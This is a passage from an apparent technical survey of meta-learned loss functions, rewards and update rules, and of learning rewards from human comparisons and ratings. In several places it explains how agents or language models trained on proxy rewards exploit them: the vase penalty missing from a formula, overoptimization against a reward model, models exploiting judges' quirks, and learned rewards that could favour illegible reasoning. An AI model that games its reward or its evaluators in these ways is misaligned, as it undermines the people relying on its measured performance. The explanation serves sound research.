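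Their alternative, AdaLFL, keeps the same two equations but never restarts the learner. It updates the loss after every inner step to suit the learner's current state, computing the task loss on held-out data. The loss can then be steep early in training and gentle later.

Raymond and colleagues compared AdaLFL with a standard loss, ML3, and a method that adjusts only the step size during training. The table gives error rates on test images, averaged over ten runs, for some of their combinations of dataset and network.

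| Dataset and network | Standard loss | ML3 | Learned step size | AdaLFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, LeNet-5 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.7% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C | 10.3% | 10.2% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 30.5% | 31.1% | 22.9% | 26.7% |
| Street-view house numbers, WideResNet | 5.1% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 4.4% |

AdaLFL had a lower error than the standard loss on all twelve combinations in the study. Learning the step size alone beat AdaLFL on three of them, shown in the last three rows. Raymond and colleagues suspect that the fixed step sizes they took from earlier work were poor choices in those cases. They also note that a learned loss tunes the step size implicitly, as φ did in the one-parameter example. Practitioners commonly lower the step size on a schedule, but no run in this comparison did, so some of AdaLFL's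 advantage over the standard loss may come from supplying such a schedule.

The shape of the loss also seems to matter, since AdaLFL beat the learned step size on the other nine combinations. Some of its losses penalised gross errors heavily at first and became more lenient during training. Others rose again when the network was almost certain of the right class, which discouraged overconfidence. Some flattened near the end and so stopped the training, which Raymond and colleagues warn could happen too early.

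A fixed learned loss can also perform worse than a standard one. In predicting Californian house prices, training with ML3's loss gave a mean squared error of 0.028, compared with 0.016 for training on squared error directly. AdaLFL, which adapts its loss during training, reached 0.015. But adapting the loss slows training, which took about 50 hours on CIFAR-100 with AdaLFL and 9 with the standard loss.

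All these methods differentiate the task loss. When that is impossible, the outer loop can try many losses and keep the best, as evolved policy gradients do for reinforcement learning. *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2022) combines the approaches by evolving formulas from simple mathematical operations and then tuning their parameters. *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment*, by researchers at Apple, uses reinforcement learning to adjust the loss during training to improve the final evaluation metric.

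### Pre-training objectives tuned by downstream results

A language model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Developers care about what the model can do afterwards, but they usually find that out only after a long training run. In *Value-Based Pre-Training With Downstream Feedback*, Ke and Fanti (2026) use an outer loop to connect every pre-training step to these later abilities.

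In their method, V-pretraining, a small network called the designer changes the targets that the language model has to predict. Normally the target gives all the probability to the token that actually comes next. The designer can move part of it to a few other tokens that the model finds plausible. Let t be the gradient of the task loss, computed on a small set of labelled examples, and p the gradient of the pre-training loss. For a small step of size η,

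L(θ − ηp) ≈ L(θ) − η t·p

The product t·p is large when a pre-training step would also reduce the task loss, so the designer is trained to increase t·p. The language model then takes an ordinary pre-training step on the new targets and is never updated directly on the labelled examples.

The approximation holds only for small steps. Ke and Fanti prove that the task loss falls by at least

η t·p − (K η²/2)‖p‖²,

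where K limits how quickly the gradient of the task loss can change and ‖p‖ is the length of p. The one-parameter example shows why the second term matters. With x = y = 2 and φ = 5, t is −8, p is −40 and K is 8. The first term promises a reduction of 32, although the whole loss is only 4. The second term subtracts 64, which leaves a change of −32 and accounts exactly for the rise from 4 to 36. Ke and Fanti don't claim that a series of good single steps adds up to a good training run, so they tested that by experiment.

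The test of V-pretraining used Qwen language models, which continued training on mathematical text with 1,024 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset as feedback. V-pretraining and ordinary pre-training ran for the same amount of time on the same hardware.

| Model | Ordinary pre-training | V-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 19.2% ± 1.2 | 22.7% ± 1.1 |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | 56.5% ± 1.6 | 59.0% ± 1.0 |
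| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 65.3% ± 1.1 | 66.2% ± 0.6 |

The percentages are the share of GSM8K test problems each model solved on the first try, with standard deviations across runs. The gain shrinks with model size, and for the largest model it is smaller than the spread between ordinary runs. Ke and Fanti also report an increase from 22.2% to 29.6% for another small model, but it comes from a single run, and they give different benchmarks for it in the text and the results table.

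Other checks on the 4-billion-parameter model moderately support the idea that the feedback itself helps. Replacing the task gradient with random numbers lowered accuracy to 54.3%, below ordinary pre-training. Targets based on the model's own predictions, without feedback, gave 57.6%, so perhaps 1.4 points of the gain depend on feedback. After Ke and Fanti removed training texts that closely resembled benchmark problems, V-pretraining led by only 0.8 points.

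The smallest model also scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge that the feedback didn't measure, with V-pretraining (35.0%) than without it (38.1%). The larger models' scores hardly changed.

Other researchers use an outer loop to alter different parts of the training signal. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) describes a network that weights each training example so that a language model trained on the weighted examples has a low loss on a chosen validation set. The network can then score examples it never trained on. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) uses an outer loss on question answering to set a language model's initial parameters and step sizes. One update from unlabelled documents then improves the model's answers to questions about them.

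### Losses fitted to the cost of decisions

Planners often use predictions to make decisions, such as where to advertise or which shares to buy. They want a model whose predictions lead to good decisions, which is not always the most accurate one. Decision-focused learning trains the model for this purpose. If the model predicts ŷ when the truth is y, and the planning software chooses the decision z(ŷ), the task loss is the true cost of that decision:

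L = cost(z(ŷ), y)

This loss is hard to train on. Suppose option A costs 0 and option B costs 1, and the software picks whichever has the lower predicted cost. If the model predicts 1 for A and 0 for B, the software picks B. Changing the predictions to 0.9 and 0.1 brings them closer to the true costs, but the software still picks B and the cost is still 1. The gradient is zero, so training can't make progress.

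Researchers therefore train on a surrogate, a substitute loss with useful gradients. Elmachtoub and Grigas designed one by hand, called SPO+. As *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) explains, SPO+ solves the planning problem for the costs 2ŷ − y, here 2 and −1, and compares the answer with the best decision. Its gradient is 2 for A and −2 for B, so training lowers the prediction for A and raises the prediction for B. But SPO+ applies only when the planning objective is linear.

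Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, learn the surrogate instead. For every training example, they generate many wrong predictions by adding noise to the true values. They run the planning software on each prediction, record the task loss of the resulting decision, and fit a simple function to those losses. The function might weight errors in some values more than others, or penalise overestimates and underestimates differently. They choose functions with only one minimum, so that training can't get stuck in a poor local one. Unlike ML3, the method doesn't train a learner while it is learning the loss.

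They tested the learned losses on three allocation problems, with scores scaled so that random predictions get 0 and perfect ones get 1.

| Problem | Squared error | Hand-designed method | Learned loss, single valley | Learned loss, unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of 50 resources | −0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Choose two websites for advertising | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
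| Build a share portfolio | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 | −0.11 |

In the first problem, a straight line had to approximate a curved relationship, and the most accurate line led to choices far worse than random ones. The learned loss allowed large errors that didn't affect the choice. Shah, Wang and colleagues included the portfolio problem as a stress test. It already has informative gradients, so a learned surrogate had little to add.

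They then examined whether a loss that fits the sampled costs well also trains a good model. On the advertising problem, five kinds of learned loss had almost the same average error on the noisy samples, between 0.0092 and 0.0106. The models trained on them scored from 0.50 to 0.92, and the loss with the smallest error produced the worst model. When they instead measured the error on predictions that the trained models made, it ranged from 0.009 to 0.056, and decision quality fell steadily as the error rose. A learned loss has to be accurate on the predictions a model reaches during training, and these samples were drawn before those predictions were known.

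Running the planning software for so many samples also takes a lot of computation. Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, run it only at intervals and train on a simple loss in between. On two types of problem, their method matched or beat the best existing methods with far fewer runs. *Locally Convex Global Loss Network for Decision-Focused Learning* (2024) uses one network for all examples instead of a separate function for each, again with a restriction that rules out poor local minima. A review, *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), notes that theoretical guarantees for surrogate losses depend heavily on how well the surrogates align with the true decision loss.

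### Who measures success

All of these methods require someone who can already measure success while the outer loop runs, though none requires an expert who can perform the task. Shah, Wang and colleagues needed the true values and a formula for the cost of each decision. Ke and Fanti needed problems with known answers. The outer loop in *Meta Additive Model* (2026), which learns how much weight to give each training example, needs a small validation set free of outliers and wrong labels.

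For ML3's reaching arm in the model-free experiments, the measure was a hand-written reward:

R = −d + 1/(d + 0.001) − |a|

Here d is the distance from the target and |a| is the size of the motor command. The middle term is about 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 1,000 at the target. Somebody had to decide to reward precision this heavily and to penalise effort. The formula has no term for breaking a vase, so if sweeping through one is faster, the outer loop will favour losses that train the arm to do it, and a better outer loop will find such losses more reliably. A designer who adds a penalty for broken vases still has to list everything else that matters, as with any hand-written reward.

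The designer can choose where and when to measure the task loss. It may rely on a simulator's hidden quantities, and new learners don't need it once the learned loss is ready. But the outer loop may evaluate it thousands of times. Raymond and colleagues use 2,500 outer updates just to initialise a loss. If each update needed a person to watch an attempt for a minute, that stage alone would take almost 42 hours.

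Because the outer loop takes so many measurements, it can also exploit noise in them. *EvoRank* (2026), in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a system for ranking search results, recommends first measuring the noise and then checking that one hand-built candidate can produce a larger effect. After the search, a held-out audit should decide which improvements count, rather than the loop's own scores. The audit can expose a loss that did well by luck, but if it uses the same formula as the outer loop, it will still miss anything that formula leaves out, such as the vase.

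## Learning a reward or an update rule from an agent's measured performance

In the ML3 experiments, the reaching arm was trained on a learned loss and evaluated with a hand-written reward. Training on a different reward from the one used for evaluation can help an agent do better on a task, because real agents plan only so far ahead, see only part of the state and stop training at some point.

### The optimal reward problem

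In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, stated the search for such a reward as an optimisation problem. Take an agent with a fixed learning algorithm and a set of rewards it could train on. The agent lives through a whole lifetime with reward r, in an environment drawn from some distribution, and leaves behind a history h. A fitness function F scores that history, for instance by counting the food the agent ate. The optimal reward is

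r* = arg max E[F(h)],

where the maximum runs over the candidate rewards and the average over environments and chance events.

The obvious candidate is the *fitness-based reward*, which gives the agent reward for exactly what F measures. If the set includes this reward, r* can't do worse than it, because the search could have returned it instead. This guarantee holds only for the agent and the distribution of environments used in the search, and it doesn't mean that anyone can find r*.

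A corridor with a goal three steps ahead shows why the two rewards can differ. The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent that looks only one step ahead expects 0 whether it steps forward or back, so it wanders until it happens to be next to the goal. If every forward step earns 1, the same agent walks straight to the goal.

The +1 reward can keep an agent from reaching the goal if the agent has ten steps and plans all of them in advance. Going straight to the goal ends the attempt and earns 3. Taking two steps forward and then stepping back and forth earns 6, because six of the ten steps are forward, but the agent finishes one step short of the goal. It could also earn 6 by reaching the goal at step nine, but it has no reason to prefer that plan because the reward is the same. With the original task reward, this agent would have reached the goal without help.

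Subtracting 1 for every backward step corrects the reward. The total then equals the agent's final distance from the start, which is 3 only at the goal, and the short-sighted agent still walks straight ahead. This correction uses the idea behind potential-based shaping, which adds to a reward without changing which policy is best. But an outer loop that tests only the short-sighted agent can't distinguish the corrected reward from the original, because that agent behaves identically under both, so a learned reward depends on the agent used to learn it as well as on the task.

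Singh and colleagues ran their own test on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of its corners. A closed box always held food, but once the agent opened it, the food escaped unless the agent ate it at the next step. Fitness was the number of meals. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step lifetime, so no behaviour could raise fitness above zero during the first half.

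They tried 54,000 rewards. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 at most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half-open. This difference led agents to practise opening boxes while there was no food, so they could already find and open them when food arrived. These agents also ran between the two boxes and ate from both, while agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one. Some other rewards led to even more box-opening but less eating, which was the same problem the far-sighted agent had in the corridor.

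### Rewards that compensate for a limit

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied an agent's planning limit from zero to nine steps ahead. The agent was a simulated bird that hunted for worms at the ends of three corridors. The designer cared about worms eaten, but the bird's own reward could include a bonus for actions it hadn't recently taken in the same state.

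At a planning depth of zero, the bird moved at random, so no reward could help. At a depth of eight or more, it could plan a path to the worm from anywhere, and the plain worm count was the best reward. At depths in between, the bonus helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other limits on an agent, with the largest benefit for agents that are neither helpless nor fully capable. If they are right, a reward learned with a weak agent may be useless or harmful for a stronger one.

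In the other foraging experiments, the bird could plan without limit but had an inaccurate representation of its surroundings. The table shows the average number of worms it ate per step.

| The bird's limit | Random behaviour | Task reward | Best reward found | Near-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a worm only when standing on it | 0.006 | 0.00001 | 0.075 | 0.115 |
| Cannot tell apart two places in a dark room | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
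| Has a wrong model of a windy spot | 0.002 | 0.034 | 0.081 | 0.083 |

In the first row, training on exactly what the designer wanted gave a far worse result than moving at random. The bird trained on the task reward kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalised places where the model's predictions kept being wrong, so the bird took the long way round.

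The reward tuned for the dark room also worked in the windy environment, where it scored 0.078. That is encouraging, but the bird had the same learning algorithm and the same kind of faulty model in both environments.

### Gradients through the learner

Searching through thousands of candidates is possible when a reward has a few adjustable numbers, but not when it is a neural network. Sorg and colleagues soon developed a gradient method, which they describe in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, for agents that plan with a model. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the approach to agents that learn their policies. Their agent trains on the task reward plus a learned reward with weight λ:

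θ′ = θ + α · ∂J₊/∂θ

φ′ = φ + η · ∂J/∂φ

As in ML3, θ stands for the learner's parameters and φ for those of the learned objective. J₊ is the expected return from both rewards together, and J is the updated policy's expected return from the task reward alone. The second gradient comes from the chain rule, also as in ML3. Following this gradient raises the learned reward for an action if making that action more likely would also raise the task return.

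Measuring J for the updated policy would normally require a new episode after every update. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the old episode and correct for the change in each action's probability.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, running each agent five times for 50 million steps, and on several simulated robots. The learned reward improved performance in most but not all cases. The Atari comparison somewhat favours the learned reward, because they searched over two extra settings for it and plotted the best results, while the baseline used the settings of a public implementation.

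This method adjusts the reward by its effect on the next policy update, so it can't learn to reward exploration whose benefit comes a hundred episodes later. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced the return of an episode with the *lifetime return*, the total task reward an agent collects from its random starting parameters to the end of training. The agent trains only on the learned reward, which a recurrent network (one with a memory) computes from the agent's whole history.

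Computing an exact gradient would require backpropagating through thousands of policy updates. Zheng and colleagues instead backpropagate through a fixed number of updates and train another network to predict the task reward the agent will receive over the rest of its lifetime.

In one of their environments, an agent has a lifetime of 200 episodes in which to find an invisible goal and then keep returning to it. The goal moves only between lifetimes. A fixed reward for one location would be wrong in most lifetimes, so a useful reward has to favour unvisited places at first and the goal once the agent has found it. In the experiments, a network learned a reward of this kind.

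The learned rewards also worked for other kinds of agent and after changes to how the environment responded to actions, where copied policies did poorly. Zheng and colleagues explain that a reward stores *what* to achieve and a policy stores *how* to achieve it. A reward takes longer to affect behaviour, because the agent must first train on it. These results show that learned rewards can transfer between learners, but the corridor is a counterexample to the claim that they always do.

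### Evolution and proposals from language models

Cutting the gradient short biases it towards objectives that help early. Evolution avoids the problem by judging an objective only after a learner has finished training on it. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) applies this to a learned loss. The outer loop makes several copies of the loss, adds random noise to the parameters of each, and trains new policies from scratch on every copy. It then moves the parameters towards the noise that led to higher final returns:

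φ′ = φ + η · (1/Vσ) · Σ F(φ + σε)·ε

Here V is the number of copies, σ the size of the noise, ε its direction and F the average final return. Suppose the loss has one parameter and two copies, with ε = 1 and ε = −1, σ = 0.1 and returns of 12 and 10. The sum is 2, and dividing by 0.2 gives 10, which is the slope of the return between the two copies. Nobody had to differentiate the training process, the environment or the return. (In practice the algorithm uses the copies' ranks instead of their raw returns.)

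The loss network takes the agent's recent states and actions as input, and in most experiments it did not receive the environment's rewards. A new policy can then train on the loss without task reward, although the outer loop needed that reward to develop the loss. Because policies would learn nothing from a random loss network, the method mixes in a standard policy-gradient loss early in the outer loop and then phases it out.

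On several simulated robots with randomised bodies or goals, policies learned faster with the evolved loss than with an off-the-shelf policy-gradient method. The loss could also train a policy on a task outside the range it evolved on. But each evaluation in the outer loop requires a complete training run.

A language model can make the search much shorter by proposing candidates as code. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with training neural networks, mostly by evolution, for learned losses, policy updates and optimisers (rules for turning gradients into parameter changes). It doesn't test learned rewards, though the same resource demands should matter there.

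A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, started from a hand-written algorithm and used the performance of earlier proposals to suggest the next one. Such a search typically evaluates tens of candidates, whereas an earlier search that mutated formulas at random needed 30,000 for a single run.

The best approach depended on what the learned component had to do:

- For the part of PPO's loss that limits policy changes, the language model's versions did worse than evolved networks on the training tasks and better on new ones. They had stayed close to PPO, which already works on many tasks.
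- For an optimiser with a few familiar inputs, the language model's proposals were clearly the best on both training tasks and new ones.
- For a more complex optimiser, whose inputs for each parameter included how inactive the neuron it feeds into was, the language model failed badly, and many of its proposals produced errors. The evolved network could use these inputs.

Goldie and colleagues also tried *distillation*, in which a new network learns to imitate the evolved one. Distilling into a network of the same size sometimes improved performance on new tasks, and it needed no further interaction with the environments. Distilling into a formula mostly gave disappointing results and became impractical with many inputs.

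Goldie and colleagues learned each algorithm only once, so luck may explain some of the differences in the results. The language model's algorithms also used settings tuned for each test environment, which gave them information that the evolved networks lacked. Language models have improved greatly since o3-mini, so the failures with complex inputs may not occur with newer models.

Code has another advantage when the outer loop learns a reward function. An engineer can read a formula and notice that it has no term for a broken vase, but it is nearly impossible to spot that omission in a network's weights. Language models can also write reward functions as code.

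### Learning the whole update rule

The outer loop can also learn the rule an agent uses to improve its behaviour from rewards. In hand-written algorithms such as PPO, people specify what the agent should predict, usually its future reward, and how those predictions should change its policy. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient, a method that learns both parts. After training on simple tasks such as grid worlds, the learned rule could train agents on Atari games.

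Google DeepMind scaled up this idea in DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in December 2025. The project's page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes a *meta-network* that takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent updates its parameters to bring its outputs closer to these targets. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so the meta-network can learn what is useful to predict. After training, some of these predictions anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how random the agent's choices would soon become.

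The outer loop runs many agents in parallel, each in its own environment and all with the same meta-network. It measures how well they perform and backpropagates through their updates to improve the meta-network. Afterwards the meta-network stays fixed and can train new agents.

The version called Disco57 learned from 57 Atari games. Its interquartile mean on those games, the average after removing the top and bottom quarters of the scores, was 13.86, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). On the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Disco57 outperformed the existing hand-designed rules, but it was tested on the same games used to train its meta-network.

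Transfer to other environments is a harder test. Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks, without having trained it on either. A later version, Disco103, also trained on these two sets. They then tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither had trained on. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on a number of benchmarks, and that it improved with more varied training environments. Training Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores.

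### What a learned rule contains

DiscoRL learns an update rule for pursuing a given reward, not the reward itself, so a better update rule won't correct omissions in the reward, such as a missing penalty for breaking a vase.

An experiment in *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, November 2026) shows the distinction clearly. It trained a meta-network of DiscoRL's design on 16 games made from random neural networks. Half of each game's reward depended on copying the choices of one random network, and the other half was a score from another. These rewards don't represent anything people want. Yet the trained rule produced better agents than the untrained one on all 26 test games, including six designed by people, so what it had learned was about how to learn.

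Gaspard also tested Disco103 and DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on the six human-designed games. The table gives average scores for five agents after 4 million steps, and higher is better.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
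| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six games, and on Breakout, agents trained with Disco103 scored barely higher than those trained with the untrained rule. This doesn't contradict the published Atari result, because Gaspard used small networks that read the console's memory, while DiscoRL developed its rule with larger networks that read the screen and trained for 20 to 200 million steps. DQN also took its highest-valued action in the tests, while agents with learned rules sampled from their action probabilities. Still, a rule that achieves record scores with one type of learner can produce mediocre scores with another.

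Comparisons between update rules can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the rules. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) reversed the controls of a simple catching game partway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, with an average lead of about 0.52 on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. But both algorithms keep training on stored experience, and their stores had different capacities. Disco103 trailed by 0.09 when Luo gave both the same capacity, and by 0.32 when Luo emptied the store as the controls reversed.

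When several agents learn together, a shared score can hide which of them improved. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained an agent with Disco103 alongside a learning partner on a navigation task. The team's return rose by 1.07, but when they paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained policy, the return was 0.12 lower than before any training. The partner had learned to compensate for the agent. An outer loop that used the team's return as its task loss would have counted the agent's training as progress.

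### Judging a reward by the language model it trains

The same two loops can improve the training signal for a language model, an approach usually called *bilevel optimisation*. Methods from 2025 and 2026 use it to tune either a numerical reward or written feedback. Ke and Fanti's closely related V-pretraining adjusts prediction targets based on how they affect the model's performance on a small set of labelled problems.

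The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. A policy for a small game can be trained from scratch thousands of times, but a large language model can't, so the outer loop has to use short training runs, smaller models or an approximation of what the next update will do. Each choice changes the learner the reward is fitted to. A reward that helps a small model, or a large one for a hundred steps, may fail with a larger model or longer training, like the +1 for stepping forward, which works until the learner can plan far enough ahead to exploit it.

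The outer measure, which the outer loop uses to score learned rewards, matters just as much. If it is the share of mathematics problems answered correctly, the learned reward can favour anything that raises this share, including reasoning that no reader can follow. If it is another model's approval, the outer loop will find rewards that train the agent to get that model's approval.

### When nothing outside the agent keeps score

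Every method so far has used an outside measure of performance, whether food eaten, a game score or correct answers. Without one, the optimal reward problem has a useless solution. An agent that chooses its own reward and judges the choice by how much reward it collects can get the highest possible score by rewarding itself for standing still.

Gershman's *Subjective functions* (December 2025) considers how an agent could choose its own goals using a higher-order objective that is defined by features of the agent instead of by an external task. The paper's main example is expected prediction error, the expected difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward it predicted.

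Such a measure can rule out the useless solution. Suppose an agent receives 1 for meeting whatever goal it sets and 0 otherwise. If the goal is to stand still, it predicts 1 and receives 1, so the error is zero. If the goal is impossible, it soon predicts 0, and the error is zero again. If the agent expects to reach a goal one time in five but could reach it four times in five with practice, the average error can be 0.6 until its predictions catch up. The measure therefore favours goals at which the agent can still improve, and the agent has to keep finding new ones.

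This works only if the predictions follow the agent's experience. Otherwise, an agent could score well by always predicting too little. It also doesn't specify which skills are worth having, so a robot arm could score as highly by getting better at smashing vases as by getting better at carrying them.

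## Learning a reward from comparisons and ratings

People can supply an outside standard without writing a formula or doing the task themselves. They watch what an agent does and judge it, and a network learns to predict their judgments and turn them into rewards. In the form that Christiano and colleagues gave this method in 2017, it works as a loop:

1. The policy acts, and the software cuts its trajectories into short clips and picks pairs of them.
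2. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's output with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.
5. The improved policy produces new clips for the person to compare.

All of this happens at the same time, so the policy keeps training while the person judges. The new clips matter because a reward model fitted only to clips of an unskilled agent has no data on what a competent one does. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements.

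### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. Most researchers use one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two clips, the probability that a judge picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

This is Jeon and colleagues' formula for human choices with two options and β = 1. Only the gap between the rewards matters, just as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Training reduces the *cross-entropy loss*, which for each pair is

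−μ ln P(A over B) − (1 − μ) ln P(B over A),

where μ is 1 if the judge chose A, 0 if the judge chose B, and ½ for a tie.

Suppose 75% of judges prefer A to B. The average loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the model also predicts 75%, which takes a reward gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. With no gap, the loss is 0.69. With a gap of 3, it is 0.80, because the model then predicts that 95% of judges prefer A, and the 25% who prefer B add a lot to the loss.

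If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the reward gap between A and C is 2.20, and the model predicts that 90% will prefer A to C. If only 60% actually prefer A to C, no three rewards can reproduce all three percentages. With equal numbers of judgments for each pair, the best fit predicts 62% for A over B, 62% for B over C and 73% for A over C, each off by 13 percentage points.

The model of the judges is wrong here, but the judges need not be careless. Half of them might rank the clips ABC from best to worst, a fifth CAB, and another fifth BCA, with the last tenth split evenly between ACB and BAC. Each judge is perfectly consistent, but they don't all share one reward, although the model assumes they do. The mismatch shows up only in the comparison of A with C, because some choice of reward gaps always fits the first two pairs exactly.

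### An hour of judging

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons, but only for small problems or with hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks and had contractors compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then took three to five seconds per pair.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained with a standard algorithm on the game's own score. These results are rough because each one with human judges comes from a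 single run, and one of the researchers made the comparisons for two of the robot tasks.

The method is meant for tasks that have no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Because each comparison carries at most one bit of information, OpenAI put the total at 900 bits.

### From robots to language models

For a language model, a "clip" is a response to a prompt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used 5,000 comparisons to change the style of a model's text and 60,000 to train it to summarise. It also warned against testing the result with the same hired judges who made the comparisons. Their approval shows only that training has satisfied them. They may not have judged by what matters, and training rewards a model for exploiting their quirks.

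*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) ran the loop in large batches. People compared summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the original human-written summaries. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained the policy using the reward model's output as the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used the same approach to produce InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. During training, a penalty was subtracted from the reward when the policy drifted from its starting point. The penalty was meant to limit overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while real performance falls.

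Both projects started from policies already trained on examples, so the method did not fully replace demonstrations. Comparisons can also provide less evidence than their number suggests. In the InstructGPT work, comparisons from the same labelling task were so closely related that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data.

### Comparisons or ratings

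Christiano and colleagues found that people gave comparisons more consistently than scores. They also tested both types of feedback in simulation, generating them from the true reward. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than predicting exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. On the Atari games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

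Ratings can carry more information than comparisons, since a choice among eight grades gives up to three bits. Kharyal and colleagues argue that earlier work did not use ratings efficiently. One existing method divides the range of returns into bands, one per grade, and pulls the predicted return of each attempt towards the middle of its grade's band, even if some attempts with that grade are better than others.

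Kharyal and colleagues' own method, R4, avoids this because its loss compares each attempt's grade with its rank, and so uses only the order of the grades. They prove that if the ratings contain no errors and the network can represent the true reward, the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that rank every higher-graded attempt above every lower-graded one.

With simulated feedback on six robot tasks, policies trained with R4 learned significantly faster than those trained with any of the four other methods on three tasks, and reached higher final returns on four tasks. Three of the other methods used comparisons. All methods received the same number of answers, although a comparison requires watching two clips and a rating only one.

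Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people give 100 ratings each on one or both of two robot tasks. Participants chose their own scales, which had 4 to 12 grades, and often gave different grades to attempts with similar true returns. R4 still beat the older rating method on both tasks. Participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but none of them made comparisons, so the study can't show whether ratings or comparisons are easier to give or produce better rewards.

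### Which pairs to ask about

Many comparisons improve the reward model only slightly. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked for comparisons of the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, favour *information gain*, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward:

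gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction).

The uncertainty, in bits, of an answer with probability p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Suppose two candidate rewards are equally plausible. They predict that the judge will choose the first clip with probabilities of 50% and 70% for one pair of clips, and 80% and 100% for another. The predictions differ by the same amount in both pairs, but the expected information gain is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.11 for the second. The answer for the first pair is mostly noise, while choosing the second clip in the second pair would rule out the candidate that predicted 100%.

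Calculating the gain requires many plausible reward models, and training each one separately is slow. Zhou and Biyik train one network and represent the uncertainty about its parameters as a 200-dimensional bell-shaped distribution. After each answer, they update the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements. They can then draw as many reward models as they need from the distribution.

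They tested this on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each. The method predicted held-out choices at least as well as four other ways of estimating uncertainty, and ran about five times as fast as training several networks. Of the three selection rules they tried, only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five methods. However, policies trained on the different methods' rewards performed about equally well. The answers in the main experiments also came from a simulated judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

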